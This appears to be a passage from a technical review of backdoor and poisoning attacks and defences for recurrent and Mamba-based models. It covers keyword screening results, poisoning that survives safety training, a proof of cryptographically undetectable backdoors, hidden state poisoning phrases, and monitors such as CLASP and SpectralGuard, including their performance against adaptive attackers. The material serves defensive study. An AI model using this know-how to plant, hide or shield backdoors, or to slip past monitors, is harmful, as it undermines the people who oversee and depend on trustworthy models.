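The tests used six trigger sentences on each of four datasets. The table gives the range of results, and its last column shows how many normal texts the method removed from an unpoisoned dataset.

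| Dataset | Poisoned texts removed | Attack success before | Attack success after | Removed from clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 98.0–100% | 98.0–99.8% | 9.7–14.7% | 0.92% |
| Encyclopedia entries | 97.5–100% | 97.4–100% | 0–2.1% | 6.91% |
| Newsgroup posts | 91.8–99.8% | 92.6–96.5% | 1.0–2.5% | 2.48% |
| News reports | 95.0–100% | 97.5–99.9% | 0.3–11.7% | 1.96% |

The remaining success rate on film reviews probably comes mostly from ordinary error, since a clean network also misclassifies 13.3% of them. At least 90% of the texts removed from poisoned datasets were poisoned. When the data were clean, every removal was a false alarm, but retraining lowered accuracy by at most about three percentage points.

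These are the strongest results for any defence tested on LSTMs here, but they depend on favourable conditions. Chen and Dai assume a single backdoor with a fixed trigger sentence. Removing texts that contain the top-ranked keyword would miss examples poisoned with a second trigger sentence that used different words. The number of poisoned texts was also 2–4% of the original number of texts, so the trigger words recurred often.

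### Limits of data screening

Reese and colleagues write that modern AI needs so much data that developers almost certainly cannot validate every sample. Some of this data comes from the internet, so even a model trained in-house may contain a backdoor.

Checking for wrong labels may not help either. In several of TrojAI's cybersecurity rounds, the evaluators inserted triggers only into harmless files and kept their correct labels, and the models still learned the backdoor.

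The poisoned share can also be very small. Reese and colleagues describe an experiment on language models in which poisoning 0.1% of the initial training data had effects that survived later safety training for three of four attack goals. For the simplest goal, making the model unusable, 0.001% was enough, far less than the share in the keyword tests.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

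*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are undetectable by any test that uses a realistic amount of computation. It gives separate results for defenders who can only query a model and for those who can inspect it fully.

The first result uses digital signatures, codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. An attacker can convert any model into one whose behaviour changes only when the input contains a valid signature. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to find such an input, which the proof assumes is infeasible. For example, guessing a 128-bit code at random would succeed about once in 3 × 10^38 attempts.

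This construction works for any model, including LSTMs, but its proof covers only tests that submit inputs and look at outputs. Someone with access to the weights might find the part that checks signatures, and a monitor that reads cell states would also use information that the proof does not account for.

The second result holds even if the defender sees the architecture, all the weights and the training data. It covers certain algorithms that learn over random features, drawing some weights at random and training only what comes after them. The attacker tampers with the random draw. The result does not cover an LSTM trained by backpropagation through time, because it does not learn this way. Echo state networks are more similar, since their recurrent weights are random and fixed, but the proof would still need extending to them.

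Despite both results, a defender can still disrupt a backdoor without finding it. For example, resetting the state at fixed intervals clears any record of a trigger, but it also erases useful memory.

### Poisoned states in Mamba and hybrid models

Newer recurrent designs can also have trained-in backdoors. *BadViM* (Wu and Zhang, 2025) puts one into Vision Mamba, a version of Mamba that classifies images. Three common defences that alter the image, including JPEG compression, did not neutralize it.

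Most of the recent work on recurrent state in language models concerns hidden state poisoning, in which a short phrase in the input erases stored information instead of leaving a record. The attacker needs no access to training.

*Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* measured the damage with true-or-false questions about 120 research abstracts, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters scored 0.24 normally and averaged 0.09 across seven such phrases, a drop of 62%. Its accuracy fell from 62%, which was already not much better than guessing, to about 55%.

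SmolLM3, a transformer of similar size, never scored below 0.98. Jamba, a hybrid with 52 billion parameters, also kept its score up with these phrases, but its score dropped sharply with some specially optimized ones. Its attention layers therefore offered only partial protection.

Instructions in the prompt raised Mamba's average score under attack a little, to 0.12 with a warning at the start and to 0.17 with a reminder just before the questions. The reminder also raised its normal score slightly.

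Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder (2026), in *CLASP*, built a detector that runs a separate Mamba model over a document and checks for unusual activations at each token. They tested it on 2,483 résumés, each in an original version, a poisoned version and a version with harmless insertions. Its F1 score, which combines the share of poisoned documents found with the share of alarms that are correct, was 99.3% when the detector had seen the same phrases in training. For phrases with a different structure, F1 averaged 91.6% and was 82.2% in the worst case.

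That worst case implies the detector flagged about 9% of the unpoisoned résumés. If only one résumé in 100 were poisoned, about one alarm in twelve would be correct. The most serious false alarms involved ordinary text such as semicolons, dashes and the word "I", which could disadvantage applicants with certain writing styles. Le Mercier and colleagues therefore recommend that a person review every flagged document. They did not test the detector against attackers who know about it.

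*SpectralGuard* (Bonetto, 2026) tests a monitor that tracks the largest factor by which Mamba multiplies its old state at each token, which plays a role similar to a forget gate. In the attacks studied, this factor fell from 0.98 to 0.32. Over ten tokens, a factor of 0.98 preserves 82% of the state, while 0.32 preserves about 0.001%. The monitor reached an F1 of 96.1% against attackers who ignored it and 84.2% against the strongest attackers who adapted to it. It added less than 15 milliseconds of delay per token.

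Bonetto also argues that for any detector that checks only a model's outputs, some input can collapse the memory and still pass. In the introduction, Bonetto presents this as proof that no output-based defence can detect these attacks, but the theorem is only that such inputs exist.

SpectralGuard detects sudden forgetting, but a latching backdoor depends on keeping a record in the state. A record held with a factor near 1 would look normal in SpectralGuard's measurements, so detecting it would also require examining the state's contents.
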